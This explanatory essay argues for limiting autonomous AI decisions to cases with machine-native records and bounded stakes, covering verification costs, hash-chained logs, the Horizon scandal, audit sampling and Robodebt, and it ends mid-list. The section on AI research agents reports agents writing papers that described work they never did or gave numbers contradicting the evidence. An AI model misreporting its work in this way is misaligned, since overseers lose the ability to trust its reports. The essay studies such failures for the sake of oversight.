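# Limiting autonomous AI decisions to domains with digital records and bounded stakes

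## The proposal and the terms it rests on

Companies and public agencies already use software to make many decisions about people, such as the size of a pension or the amount of a utility bill. As AI systems grow more capable, their operators must choose which decisions a system may make alone and which need a person. Two cases show how much these decisions can differ.

A customer asks an online shop to refund a pair of shoes that never arrived. The carrier scanned the parcel at every depot, and the last scan marks it as lost in a sorting centre. A program can read those scans and issue the refund. If it makes a mistake, the shop loses the price of the shoes, and anyone who doubts the refund can check the same scans.

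A family court deciding which parent a child will live with hears the parents, a social worker and perhaps the child, and weighs what they say. A mistake can do the child lasting harm, and no log exists that would expose it. People who knew Bridget Lindley, who worked at the Family Rights Group, recall in the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory's *Bridget Lindley Memorial Lecture 2026* (2026) that she believed nobody could judge a family's situation just by reading about it. Sir Geoffrey Vos (2025), in *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, given while he was head of civil justice in England and Wales, said that judicial decisions do not always have a single right answer. In cases about children, he thought, what counts may be whether society accepts the outcome. He also conceded that some parents might prefer a machine because it would take the emotion out. Automating custody decisions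 is therefore a problem partly because people would hate it, but also because nobody could tell afterwards whether the machine had decided well.

The proposal is to let an AI system decide alone only in cases like the parcel, where the facts are already in digital records and the harm from one wrong decision is limited. All other cases go to a person, which practitioners call escalation.

The proposal is appealing largely because the usual alternative, requiring a human signature on every decision, is weak. Vos expected that checking a machine's advice in every case would be very expensive and slow, if it remained possible at all. In a later lecture to the Supreme Court of New South Wales, which Legal Futures reported in *Vos: Humans "likely to accept" AI judges for small disputes*, he said that pressure of time and money would lead a judge given 1,000 machine-made decisions to approve them.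 If he is right, judges would sign the decisions without providing real oversight. Within its limits, the proposal drops the signature and relies on people being able to check any decision later.

Vos (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, predicted that machines will decide routine cases, at first only where the parties agree, and argued that society must work out which judicial decisions AI should never take. His limits depend on routine questions and consent, whereas the proposal's depend on digital records and bounded stakes. His usual example is personal injury damages, where the law may be close to mechanical but the facts come from medical reports and the sums can be very large. Official policy is more cautious than Vos's prediction. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from October 2026, allows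 AI to support judicial decisions in England and Wales but not to replace them.

A closer match is the AI arbitrator that the American Arbitration Association's international arm announced in December 2025. According to Legal Futures, the system takes only two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone, up to a certain value, and a human arbitrator reviews each draft award. These rules limit both the evidence and the amount at stake. But much of the proposal depends on the difference between a file of documents, which the AI arbitrator uses, and a record that a system wrote by itself.

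### Evidence, checks, stakes and domain

Machine-native evidence means records that a system writes automatically as events happen, such as transaction logs, delivery scans or test results, and that settle the question to be decided. The term is not established, but several writers have described similar ideas. Vos has asked what rules of "technologically verified evidence" the courts should adopt, according to New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age*. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, describes laboratory robots of the 2000s that logged their hypotheses in machine-readable form, which made each claim "auditable by construction".

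A digital document is a file that a person wrote or supplied, such as a photo of a broken vase. The photo is as digital as a delivery scan, but it is weaker evidence than a log because someone chose the angle and sent it in to support a claim.

A checkable decision is one that someone other than the decider can test for correctness, with a reasonable amount of time and money, from evidence that still exists. A second copy of the same machinery does not qualify as an independent tester. *Grading the Graders* (2026), which sorts methods of verifying what language models produce, counts a check as objective only if its errors are independent of the errors of the system under test. A measurement or the result of running the code meets this standard, but an answer from another language model does not, because the two models tend to go wrong in the same ways. The evidence must also include a record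 of what the program did, which the code alone does not provide. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with published code but only 38% with the random seeds or execution traces that an outsider would need to reproduce a run.

Bounded stakes means a known upper limit on the harm one decision can do. A money cap, reversibility, or both can set this limit. Harm that is usually small does not count as bounded unless its worst case also has a known limit.

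The deployment domain is the stated set of cases, actions and users for which a system is allowed to decide. For the parcel program, it might be refunds of up to £50 on domestic orders where the carrier's own record marks the parcel as lost, with power to pay but not to close accounts. The domain is worth writing down because a good result in one setting can be weak evidence about another. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of a sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic, which did well when the company validated it internally and far worse in hospitals.

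Two of these terms, the evidence and the stakes, give a grid.

| | Stakes bounded | Stakes not bounded |
|---|---|---|
| **Facts in system records** | Refund for a parcel that the carrier's scans mark as lost | Cutting power to a district when grid sensors register an overload |
| **Facts not in system records** | Refund for a coat that the buyer says smells of smoke | Child custody ruling |

The proposal would let an AI decide autonomously only in the case of the lost parcel. It excludes the power cut because the stakes are not bounded. Engineers could reconstruct every reading afterwards, but that would not help a hospital that had already lost power. It also excludes the coat, because the shop could not find out how often it was wrong. This exclusion is harder to accept, since the shop could tolerate mistakes about coats all year.

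Cases also move between cells more easily than the grid suggests. Suppose the carrier's scan marks the parcel as delivered, but the customer says it never came. The price and product are the same and a system record still exists, but the record no longer settles the dispute.

### What a check costs

Why should the cost of checking decide where AI may act, when the obvious test is how good the AI is? The fullest answer comes from three economists, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model every task has two costs, one for getting a machine to do it and one for getting a human to verify the result. In the simplest version of the model these are

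cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

Here i is how hard the task is to automate, and K is the effective computing power available. In the second line, w is the wage of the person checking, S is that person's accumulated experience, and t is the feedback latency, the time before the truth about an outcome is known. This latency is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment.

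A hypothetical example shows how much t dominates the cost. Suppose a checker earns £20 an hour and S is 1. If it takes a minute to find out whether a decision was right, the check costs about 33p; if it takes ten years, it costs about £1.75 million. No firm would pay someone to wait that long, but Catalini and colleagues treat the figure as the price of taking responsibility for a decision for as long as an error in it could stay hidden.

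Each cost is then compared with a threshold. Automation pays when it costs less than the human wage, and verification is affordable when it costs less than a budget B, the most anyone will spend on checking. Work that passes both tests falls in what the economists call the Safe Industrial Zone. Work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify falls in the Runaway Risk Zone, where firms have a reason to automate it anyway. The Human Artisan Zone holds work that is affordable to verify but not yet cheap to automate, and the Pure Tacit Zone holds work that fails both tests.

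The parcel refund belongs in the Safe Industrial Zone because the scans exist before anyone asks for the money, so t is close to zero. Custody fits the model badly because the formula assumes that the truth eventually becomes known. If Vos is right that some cases have no single right answer, waiting longer will not help.

The zones also shift over time. More computing power makes every task cheaper to automate, whereas verification gets cheaper only if checkers gain experience or feedback gets faster. Without intervention, the Runaway Risk Zone therefore grows. Catalini and colleagues add that automation can erode checkers' skills by removing the routine work through which people build experience. This applies in safe domains too, since a clerk who has not decided a refund in three years may not be good at auditing one. Using a second AI as the checker lowers the measured cost, but in the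 model it also raises the risk of correlated error, in which one fault makes many decisions wrong in the same way and the checker shares that fault.

In these terms, the proposal is to stay in the Safe Industrial Zone and use system records to shorten t. The economists recommend much the same, calling for "verification-grade" data, such as audited traces and provenance logs, so that people can settle claims quickly.

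However, B, the budget for checking, depends on what a failure would cost the deployer. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to hire expert checkers where failure is expensive, as in health care or defence, and to let the budget collapse where the penalty is small. Bounded stakes make the penalty small, so the cap that makes a wrong refund tolerable also removes most of the reason to look for one. A £40 purchase will never justify paying someone to spend an hour checking it. Only very cheap checks are worth making, which links the two halves of the proposal, because a lower cap requires better records to keep checking cheap. Even then, there are more decisions than the available people can check, and Catalini and colleagues conclude that checkers will have to work from samples.

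All of this follows from the model's assumptions. It is not a measurement of what a check costs in any real trade.

### Where the systems themselves do better

A second reason to prefer checkable work is that AI seems to be better at it. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The context is how to measure AI's ability to do AI research, where most tests have an automatic scorer and systems have improved rapidly.

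They cite evidence from their own group. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an AI agent, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The papers' original authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but both of their papers got clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. Two papers is a tiny sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work.

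A larger test from outside that group supports the same conclusion. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) had nine frontier agents each write 15 follow-up papers, using directions and conditions that scientists at US national laboratories had supplied. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. This somewhat supports the proposal, since the records made it possible to catch false claims in papers that looked plausible.

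Research papers are very different from refunds, and the size of the gap Kirgis and colleagues measured may soon be out of date; they plan to repeat their test on newer models. A benchmark's scorer also runs every time, whereas a shop may leave a fully verifiable refund decision unchecked because checking is nobody's job.

### Four conditions

Whether the restriction makes oversight easier in practice, or only makes it look easier, depends on four things being true at once.

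1. The record holds the fact in issue. Scans can establish where a parcel went, but they are no help in a quarrel about what was in the box.
2. A checker can use the record cheaply. The evidence has to survive, the checker has to be able to read it, and the check has to cost less than the case is worth to whoever pays for it.
3. Total losses stay bounded. A £50 cap on each refund still permits £50 million of losses across a million refunds, if one fault gets them all wrong.
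4. The boundary holds. Permission to use a system for lost parcels is permission for that use and not for the model behind it, which could just as easily rule on smoky coats or suspended accounts. Scope creep is the growth of a system's use beyond the domain that justified it, whether someone planned the growth or nobody noticed.

Three fields already work under roughly this kind of restriction. Online dispute resolution settles complaints and small claims over the internet, including refund decisions by large marketplaces. Automated claims processing uses software to accept, price or refuse claims, such as insurance claims. An agent sandbox is an isolated computing environment where an AI agent can run programs and change files, while its operator logs the commands and limits what the agent can reach outside it.

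## What makes a digital record usable as evidence

When a worker in a sorting centre scans a parcel, the scanner records the time, the place and the parcel number, and the carrier's server stores the record. If the parcel is lost and the customer asks for a refund two weeks later, the shop's program reads the record and pays. Months after that, an auditor may read the same record to check whether the program was right. The record helps the auditor only if nothing went wrong from the scan to the audit, and five tests cover most of what can go wrong.

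1. Who wrote it? A depot scan passes, because neither the scanner nor the worker holding it gains anything from the refund. A shop's own note that the customer confirmed receipt fails, because the shop saves money if people believe it.
2. Did it exist before the dispute? The scan did. A statement in which the driver recalls, after the complaint, leaving the parcel with a neighbour did not.
3. Would later changes show? They would if the carrier gave an outsider a fingerprint of its log every night. They would not in a spreadsheet that any manager can overwrite.
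4. Would missing entries show? If receipts carry serial numbers, a jump from 41 to 43 gives the gap away. A folder of delivery photos looks the same whether or not someone has deleted one.
5. Does it record the fact in issue? A "lost" scan does, when the question is whether the carrier lost the parcel. Tax records did not in Robodebt, the Australian welfare scheme that inferred people's fortnightly earnings from yearly totals.

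Engineers have good answers to the second and third tests, partial answers to the first and fourth, and none to the fifth.

Ordinary business logs make poor evidence, even where their weaknesses have known fixes. Kamimura (2026) gives three reasons in *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)*. People with access can edit or delete entries without leaving a trace, and nobody can prove that no entries are missing. The log is also usually under the sole control of the company being audited, so the auditor has to trust the company in order to check it. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. Anyone may submit one, and submission doesn't imply endorsement.

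### A log with three entries

The usual remedy is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly find a second text that gives the same string. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Here is a chain for a single parcel, with the hashes cut to four characters (real ones typically have 64).

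| Entry | What happened | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday 09:10, accepted at Leeds | none | a3f1 |
| 2 | Tuesday 02:40, arrived at Derby hub | a3f1 | 7c09 |
| 3 | Thursday 18:00, marked lost at Derby hub | 7c09 | e552 |

The carrier then signs the last hash, e552, with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone can use the matching public key, which the carrier publishes, to confirm that the holder of the private key signed e552. Since e552 depends on entry 3, which contains 7c09, which depends on entry 2, and so on back to the first entry, one signature covers the whole log.

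Suppose someone changes "Derby" to "Bristol" in entry 2. Its hash no longer matches the 7c09 recorded in entry 3. The forger can correct entry 3, but then its hash is no longer e552 and the signature fails. Swapping entries 2 and 3 or deleting entry 2 fails for the same reason, since entry 3 would no longer follow the entry whose hash it contains.

Deleting entries from the end is easier. If the forger deletes entry 3, the two remaining entries still fit together. Only someone who already knows there were three entries, or who has seen e552, can detect the deletion.

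The chain also doesn't help if a worker at the Derby hub put the parcel on the wrong van on Wednesday and never scanned it, because there was never an entry to remove. *Transformation Evidence and Coverage Reconciliation for Auditable Data Disclosure* (Doğru, 2026), another Internet-Draft, treats this as the central weakness of signed logs. Kamimura is more optimistic and aims for "provably complete" audit trails. The mathematical proofs involved show that a later version of a log still contains everything in an earlier version, which is useful. Doğru's narrower claim is safer, though, because the proofs cannot show that every event entered the log.

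Detecting the unscanned van requires a second record kept by someone else. Doğru applies this to a gateway between an automated client and a database. The gateway writes a receipt each time it passes data to the client, and the database separately counts the queries it answers. An auditor compares the two and sorts each item into one of five groups: matched, activity without a receipt, a receipt without activity, excluded by a rule declared in the comparison's settings, or undecidable. If someone has reset the database's counters, the comparison returns an error for the whole period, so an attacker can't get a clean report by wiping them.

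In one case that Doğru measured, a three-second difference between two clocks made a properly recorded access look like a bypass of the gateway in the comparison. A clean result does not show that each query had its own receipt, because a single receipt naming a table can account for any number of queries to that table. If the same company runs the gateway and the database, it can also falsify both records.

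### Why an operator's own log is weak evidence against it

Tamper-evident logging takes little time, and its proofs are small. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a prototype that records what AI agents do on a person's own computer. It arranges the hashes of the entries in a tree instead of a single chain, so a checker can confirm one entry without reading the rest. Logging an action took a median of under 1.3 milliseconds, and the proof that one entry belonged to a log of 10,000 was 448 bytes, about the size of a short paragraph of text.

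The prototype protects the log from the agents but not from the owner of the machine. Zhang concedes that anyone with full administrator access could stop the program, change the stored data and rebuild the tree.

A carrier has the same power over its own chain. It can alter Tuesday's entry, recompute every later hash, sign the new ending and produce a flawless log. The customer could challenge the log only if somebody outside the company had kept the old hash, e552. Kamimura therefore recommends external anchoring, in which the operator regularly deposits its latest hash with an independent party, such as a timestamping service. After a deposit, the operator cannot rewrite earlier entries without producing a mismatch. It can still alter newer entries before the next deposit, so hourly anchoring is better than daily. It can also write a false entry to begin with, in which case anchoring proves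 only when the entry was made.

The developer of an open-source logging tool makes a related argument in *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post about the record-keeping article of the EU's AI Act. People usually consult a log when they have stopped trusting whoever kept it, perhaps in a dispute 18 months after the event, and extra detail doesn't help then because it all comes from the same party. The developer wants a checking program that shares no code with the logging program, so that a stranger can recompute the result. Such a check can expose tampering, but not an entry that was wrong when the operator recorded it, because that entry will still verify.

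A record's value as evidence depends heavily on whether it goes against the interests of the party that made it. When a carrier's scan marks a parcel as lost, the carrier is admitting something that costs it money, and few people would demand cryptographic proof before believing it. A scan that marks the parcel as delivered comes from the same scanner and database, but it protects the carrier. A refund program that pays claims based on "lost" scans therefore relies on much better evidence than one that rejects claims based on "delivered" scans, although both read the same field. A sensible deployment domain might let the program pay claims but not reject them.

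### What a record proves and what it means

All of this concerns whether an event happened as recorded, but many disputes are about other questions. The clearest attempt to separate the two kinds of dispute comes from work on purchases by AI agents.

If an agent shops on someone's behalf, the seller needs to know that the person authorised it. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google launched in 2025, uses signed mandates to show this. An Intent Mandate records what the user wants, a Cart Mandate fixes the goods and price, and a Payment Mandate authorises the charge. A court or card company can check these mandates instead of relying only on the agent's own account of the purchase. Card networks such as Visa already have rules on which records count when a customer disputes a payment.

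Stone (2026) proposes the Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol (*ADRP*) for settling disputes over such purchases. It is an individual's Internet-Draft and has no status as a standard. Stone works for SwarmSync.AI, the company that would select the first arbitrators. Stone notes that a valid proof of what an agent did does not prove that the agent did what its user wanted, and the draft divides disputes on that basis.

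Cryptographic disputes are those that code can settle from the records, such as whether the hash chain is broken, the agent's authority had expired, or the agent bought something outside the scope of the Cart Mandate. The draft forbids sending these disputes to an arbitrator. Semantic disputes are about meaning or quality, such as whether the goods were fit for the buyer's purpose, and an arbitrator must decide them.

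In Stone's worked example, all the evidence is digital and none of it is in doubt, but the case still needs a judgment. A small business tells its agent to book a hotel room in Portland, meaning Portland, Oregon, and the agent books a $250 room in Portland, Maine. The log is genuine and shows exactly what the agent did, but the mandate did not specify the state. A panel of AI arbitrators finds the agent's choice reasonable, returns $175 to the business and gives $75 to the seller. The business also forfeits half of its $25 filing fee, which leaves it $87.50 out of pocket for a room it could not use.

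The draft's remedy is to write the meaning down in advance. A Cart Mandate can include acceptance criteria that a program can test, such as a required state or a delivery deadline. If the purchase passes every check, software closes the case. This can work, but somebody has to foresee the ambiguity, and a user who thought to specify Oregon would not have had this dispute anyway. Stone recognises the problem and proposes a 90-day trial, in which operators would fall back on human review if fewer than 30% of mandates had adequate checks after the first month. The draft reports no field results. Its estimates of a 25% to 45% chance that a typical mandate would have good enough criteria came from members of a panel of AI agents that helped to draft the proposal.

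Splitting disputes into two kinds also gives people a reason to disguise one kind as the other. For example, a seller who delivered something useless would rather argue about signatures than about quality. Stone therefore requires a check that the evidence fits the type of claim.

A signature is also limited because it shows which key signed a mandate but not what the key's owner intended. Stone lists "hallucinated mandates", which a confused or compromised system produces for purchases the user never intended, as an unsolved risk for all but the highest tier of transactions. The American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce*, from April 2026, offers four questions for such disputes: who is behind an action, on whose behalf they act, what the parties agreed and what authority the agent had. Signed mandates help answer the first two. For the third, they preserve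 the wording of the agreement, but in the hotel case that wording lacked a necessary word.

In 2025, Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, ran a market on whether President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine would wear a suit before July. In June he went to a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers. The footage was public and nobody thought it was fake. Several news outlets called the outfit a suit, but other people disagreed. Traders had by then put about $200 million through the market. Polymarket leaves contested outcomes to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA. They settled on "No", which infuriated those who had bet "Yes". Some of the losers accused large token holders of voting for their own bets.

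The market passed the first four tests about as well as any record can, but it failed the fifth because the footage showed what the president wore and not whether it was a suit. Even a perfect record of his clothes would not have settled that. The case also complicates the idea of bounded stakes. Each trader could lose only what they had put in, but a single interpretation of the word "suit" decided every bet at once.

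### The Post Office Horizon case

The Polymarket traders could at least see the evidence, but most of the people whom the British Post Office prosecuted based on its Horizon accounting system could not.

Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu built and ran, recorded transactions at post office counters from 1999 and calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. If a branch held less, the system showed a shortfall, and the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. It also prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. But Horizon only calculated shortfalls and did not detect whether anyone had taken cash, and faults in the software could create a shortfall where no money was missing.

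So Horizon did badly on several tests. The record came from the prosecutor's own system. The High Court found in 2019 that Fujitsu staff could change branch data remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. The figure prosecutors relied on also did not record the fact in issue.

Fujitsu kept a better record in an audit store, which, according to the 2019 judgment, held a complete and accurate account of events in each branch, down to the keystrokes. Its contract required it to supply this data to the Post Office, but it charged for access, and cost may be one reason why the Post Office did not always get the data. The judge said that cost is no excuse for failing to obtain or disclose important evidence. Keeping good logs is not enough, because people went to prison in this case without anybody properly checking them.

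The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) puts the number of wrongful convictions in the hundreds, while Dillon's *Government considers ending 'computer is right' rule following Horizon scandal* puts it at over 900. Parliament quashed convictions en masse by statute in 2024. The benefits department had also prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's support, and Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that reviews of those cases were still delayed in July 2026.

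English law has made computer evidence hard to challenge. Under a 1984 statute, prosecutors could use a computer-produced document only if they showed that the machine had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the contents. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and since 2000 courts have instead presumed that a computer was operating correctly. A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the burden then moves to whoever relies on the evidence. But the other side usually holds the material that would show a fault.

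That presumption was still law in March 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records an attempt in the House of Lords to abolish it. Baroness Chakrabarti's amendment would have admitted computer evidence only where nobody challenged it, where nobody reasonably could, or where the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment on 10 March. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, believed after meeting the minister that she would tackle the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases. He complained that this would leave the presumption in place. He also cited a letter from the minister describing stricter rules in France, which requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and in Germany, which requires systems to pass formal tests before anyone relies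 on their output.

The presumption's role in the convictions is less clear than the campaign against it suggests. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* notes that, to its author's knowledge, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a case against a subpostmaster, though courts can trust computer evidence without citing a rule. The Ministry of Justice blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and argues that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. This account is partly self-serving, since it makes reform look less urgent, but it fits what happened with the audit store.

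The practical problem is that people disputing a digital record may not have access to the system that produced it. According to Westminster Brief, Baroness Kidron asked during the March debate how someone harmed by a glitch could make their case without that access. A customer whose refund claim fails because of a "delivered" scan stands to lose £40 rather than their liberty, but they can't inspect the scanner either.

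### Photos that nobody took

Horizon was a machine-native record that people trusted too much. Photos of damaged goods, by contrast, were always weak evidence, and AI has made them much easier to fake. A buyer who wants a refund for an intact vase can now ask an image model to add cracks.

There are few public figures on how often this happens, and most come from companies that sell fraud detection. Forter, one such company, estimated in late 2025 that the use of AI-doctored images in refund claims had risen by more than 15% since the start of that year. Without a starting number, that increase doesn't show how common the practice is. AppZen, which sells software for checking expenses, found that AI-made receipts were about 14% of the fraudulent documents it caught in September 2025, up from none a year earlier. Those documents came mostly from employees' expense claims, not refund claims,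 and the figure excludes any fakes that AppZen missed.

An older, widely quoted figure for insurance comes from Allianz's British arm, which reported that cases of people using apps to alter images or documents rose by 300% between 2021–22 and 2022–23. That covers ordinary editing as well as AI, and most of the period came before good image generators were widely available. None of these figures gives the share of all claims that rest on an AI-made photo, which a shop or insurer would need to know to decide whether to keep accepting photos.

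In a case from China in November 2025, a buyer of live crabs sent the seller videos of dead ones and got a refund. The seller, who came from a family of crab farmers, noticed that the numbers of males and females changed between videos and that one crab had nine legs. Police confirmed that the videos were fabricated and detained the buyer for eight days. Catching the fake relied on the seller's detailed knowledge of crabs, and image models are getting better at avoiding anatomical errors.

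Content provenance marks, which apply hashes and signatures to media, are the main technical response. Under the leading standard, from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a camera can sign a photo when it takes it, and editing software can add a signed note of each change. An image generator can also label its output as AI-made. If a claimant's photo arrives with an intact camera signature, the insurer has decent evidence of which device produced it and whether anyone has altered it since.

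A missing mark proves very little. Many devices add none, and a screenshot or an upload to a messaging app can strip the mark from a genuine photo. Fraudsters can use a generator that doesn't label its images. An insurer that refused all unmarked photos would turn away honest customers with older phones, who might be the majority.

Marks can also be wrong. In 2025 Nikon revoked its signing certificates after a photographer found that one camera's multiple-exposure mode could put a valid signature on an image that should not have been signed. Even a camera that works correctly will sign a photo of a screen showing a fake image.

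Law reform may not cover these images either. The Ministry of Justice suggested limiting any change in the presumption to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and excluding material that a device captures, such as digital photographs. That distinction has become harder to apply because a phone's own software can now invent part of a picture.

With better marks, a photo would still have to pass the fifth test. The shop needs to know whether the vase broke in transit, but a customer who drops it at home can take a genuine photo of the pieces.

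## Checking decisions by sample and capping the losses

Suppose a large retailer lets a program decide a million refund claims a year, each worth up to $200, and its records pass all five tests. The retailer still doesn't know how often the program is wrong until someone checks its decisions, which can happen in three ways. A replay reruns an old decision from the stored inputs to see whether the result is the same. An audit sample is a random selection of past decisions that someone checks to estimate the overall error rate. In an appeal, a customer challenges a decision on their claim that they think is wrong.

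| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Altered records, unrecorded changes to the program, results that vary from run to run | A wrong rule that the program applies consistently, or a false record |
| Audit sample | Any mistake the checker can recognise, including those nobody complains about | Mistakes the checker can't recognise, and many rare ones |
| Appeal | Mistakes that hurt someone who notices and has the time to object | Mistakes in the customer's favour, and harm to people who give up |

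Replay usually costs the least, since a computer can rerun the whole year's decisions without human help. If a claim that succeeded in March fails in June on the same inputs, something has changed that the retailer should know about. Replay is harder with language models, because they can give different answers to the same input and because a faithful replay needs the exact version of the model, which the supplier may have withdrawn.

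However, a replay only confirms that the program is consistent. If the program wrongly treats parcels held at customs as lost, every replay will match because it will refund the same parcels each time.

Appeals bring in facts that the records lack, such as whether the customer's parcel came. But nobody appeals against a refund they shouldn't have received, and few people appeal even health insurance decisions, so few will appeal over $40. A low appeal rate is therefore weak evidence of a low error rate. Customers also need a way to appeal. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Of these, 37 clearly described records of what the agent did, four clearly described validators independent of the agent, and only one clearly described a way for people to challenge the agent's actions. The study covered only what the documents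 disclosed, so some of these systems may have better arrangements than the documents show.

### How much a clean sample proves

Only the audit sample gives an error rate. If the checker examines n decisions and finds no errors, how high could the program's error rate still be?

Call the true error rate p, and call the detection rate s, which is the share of wrong decisions in the sample that the checker recognises as wrong. A decision picked at random shows up as an error only if it is wrong and the checker notices, which has probability p × s. The chance that this never happens in n decisions is

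(1 − p·s)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n·p·s)

By convention, statisticians rule out any error rate that would have produced a clean sample less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives n·p·s = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. So with 95% confidence,

p < 3 / (n·s)

For the retailer, with 3,000 decisions sampled out of a million, this gives:

| Detection rate s | Highest plausible error rate | Wrong decisions a year | Loss at $200 each |
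|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 | $200,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 2,000 | $400,000 |
| 0 | No bound | Up to all 1,000,000 | Up to $200 million |

In the bottom row, the checker approves everything, so the sample is always clean and gives no evidence that the decisions were right. The $200 million figure comes from the cap alone.

The total number of decisions hardly affects how large a sample is needed. A sample of 3,000 would give the same bound on the error rate for a hundred million refunds as for one million, so auditing is much cheaper per decision for a large operator. At ten minutes a case, 3,000 checks take 500 hours, or about a third of one employee's year. Doubling the share of errors the auditor catches tightens the bound exactly as much as doubling the sample, so checking twice as many cases half as carefully may gain nothing.

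The number 3 applies only to a sample with no errors. It rises to about 4.7 if the auditor finds one error and to about 6.3 if the auditor finds two. The sample must also be random, and nobody running the program should know in advance which cases the auditor will pick. An auditor who looks only at large refunds or at complaints may find more mistakes, but can't use the formula.

A random sample can easily miss errors in rare types of case. Suppose 1,000 of the million claims come from customers on military bases, whose parcels travel through a postal system with different scans. The sample will include about three of them. If the program gets half of these claims wrong, the chance that the sample contains none of the mistakes is still more than one in five. The overall error rate would be accurate, since 500 errors in a million is a tiny rate, but it would not reveal how often the program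 fails these customers. To show that the error rate for this group is below 1%, the retailer would need a separate sample of about 300 of their claims, even if the checker made no mistakes.

### How many mistakes happen before anyone notices

A sample can also work as an alarm. If the auditor checks a fraction f of all decisions and recognises a mistake with probability s, each wrong decision has a chance of f × s of being caught. On average, about 1/(f·s) wrong decisions occur before the auditor catches the first. The retailer checks 3,000 decisions in a million, so f is 0.003 and the average is 333 if the auditor recognises every mistake, or 667 if the auditor recognises half of them. Even an auditor who recognises every mistake has a one in twenty chance of catching none of the first 1,000 or so wrong decisions.

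The retailer must add to this the losses from wrong decisions made while the sampled cases wait for review. Suppose a software update makes the program misjudge 5% of claims, or about 137 a day. A perfect auditor who checked each sampled case immediately would typically catch the fault in two or three days, after losses of up to $67,000. If the sampled cases wait 30 days for review, the program makes roughly another 4,100 wrong decisions, costing up to $820,000. For a fault like this, reviewing cases sooner would save far more than enlarging the sample.

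If nobody recognises the fault, it produces 50,000 wrong decisions in a year and costs up to $10 million, although no refund exceeds $200. A cap on each decision still allows large total losses when errors are correlated, and a program's errors are correlated because it repeats the same mistake in every case that triggers it. Fifty clerks working separately will make different mistakes, some of which colleagues will notice.

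A cap on total losses helps even if the checker is useless. The retailer could set a daily refund budget and have the program stop when it runs out. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe how an AI agent running a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. They attribute this to failures throughout the agent's operation rather than a single bad output. Unlike a cap on each sale, a budget limits this kind of loss.

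Still, a budget has to leave room for busy days. A budget set 10% above normal spending would stop a fault that doubled payouts, but not one that raised them by 5%. A budget also doesn't limit wrongful refusals, because they save the retailer money.

### Losses that the cap leaves out

The $200 cap covers direct loss, meaning the money the decision itself moves or withholds, but not the consequential loss that follows. For example, a customer wrongly refused $200 might miss a rent payment, pay a bank charge and spend three evenings on the phone, none of which will appear in the retailer's accounts.

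Reversibility can mislead in a similar way. A retailer can in principle reverse a refused refund by paying later, but whether it does depends on someone finding the mistake, having the authority to correct it and reaching the customer before the harm spreads. Shi and DiFranzo found a recovery mechanism clearly visible in only two of their 63 documents. They also point out that restoring files doesn't recall a message an agent has already sent.

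### Robodebt

Robodebt ran in Australia from about July 2015 to November 2019 and used fixed rules, not AI. It was meant to recover welfare benefits from people who had under-reported their earnings. By law, benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often gave only a total for the year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains how the Department of Human Services converted annual totals into fortnightly earnings. The student in the example below and the benefit rules in its last step are invented. All sums are in Australian dollars.

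1. The department took the person's yearly pay from the tax office. The student earned $13,000 between July and December, then lost the job and claimed benefits from January to June.
2. The system spread the pay evenly over the 26 fortnights of the tax year, which gave $500 a fortnight.
3. It compared this with what the person had reported. The student had truthfully reported no earnings from January to June, so the system showed $500 of undeclared income in each of 13 fortnights.
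4. The department asked the person to explain the difference.
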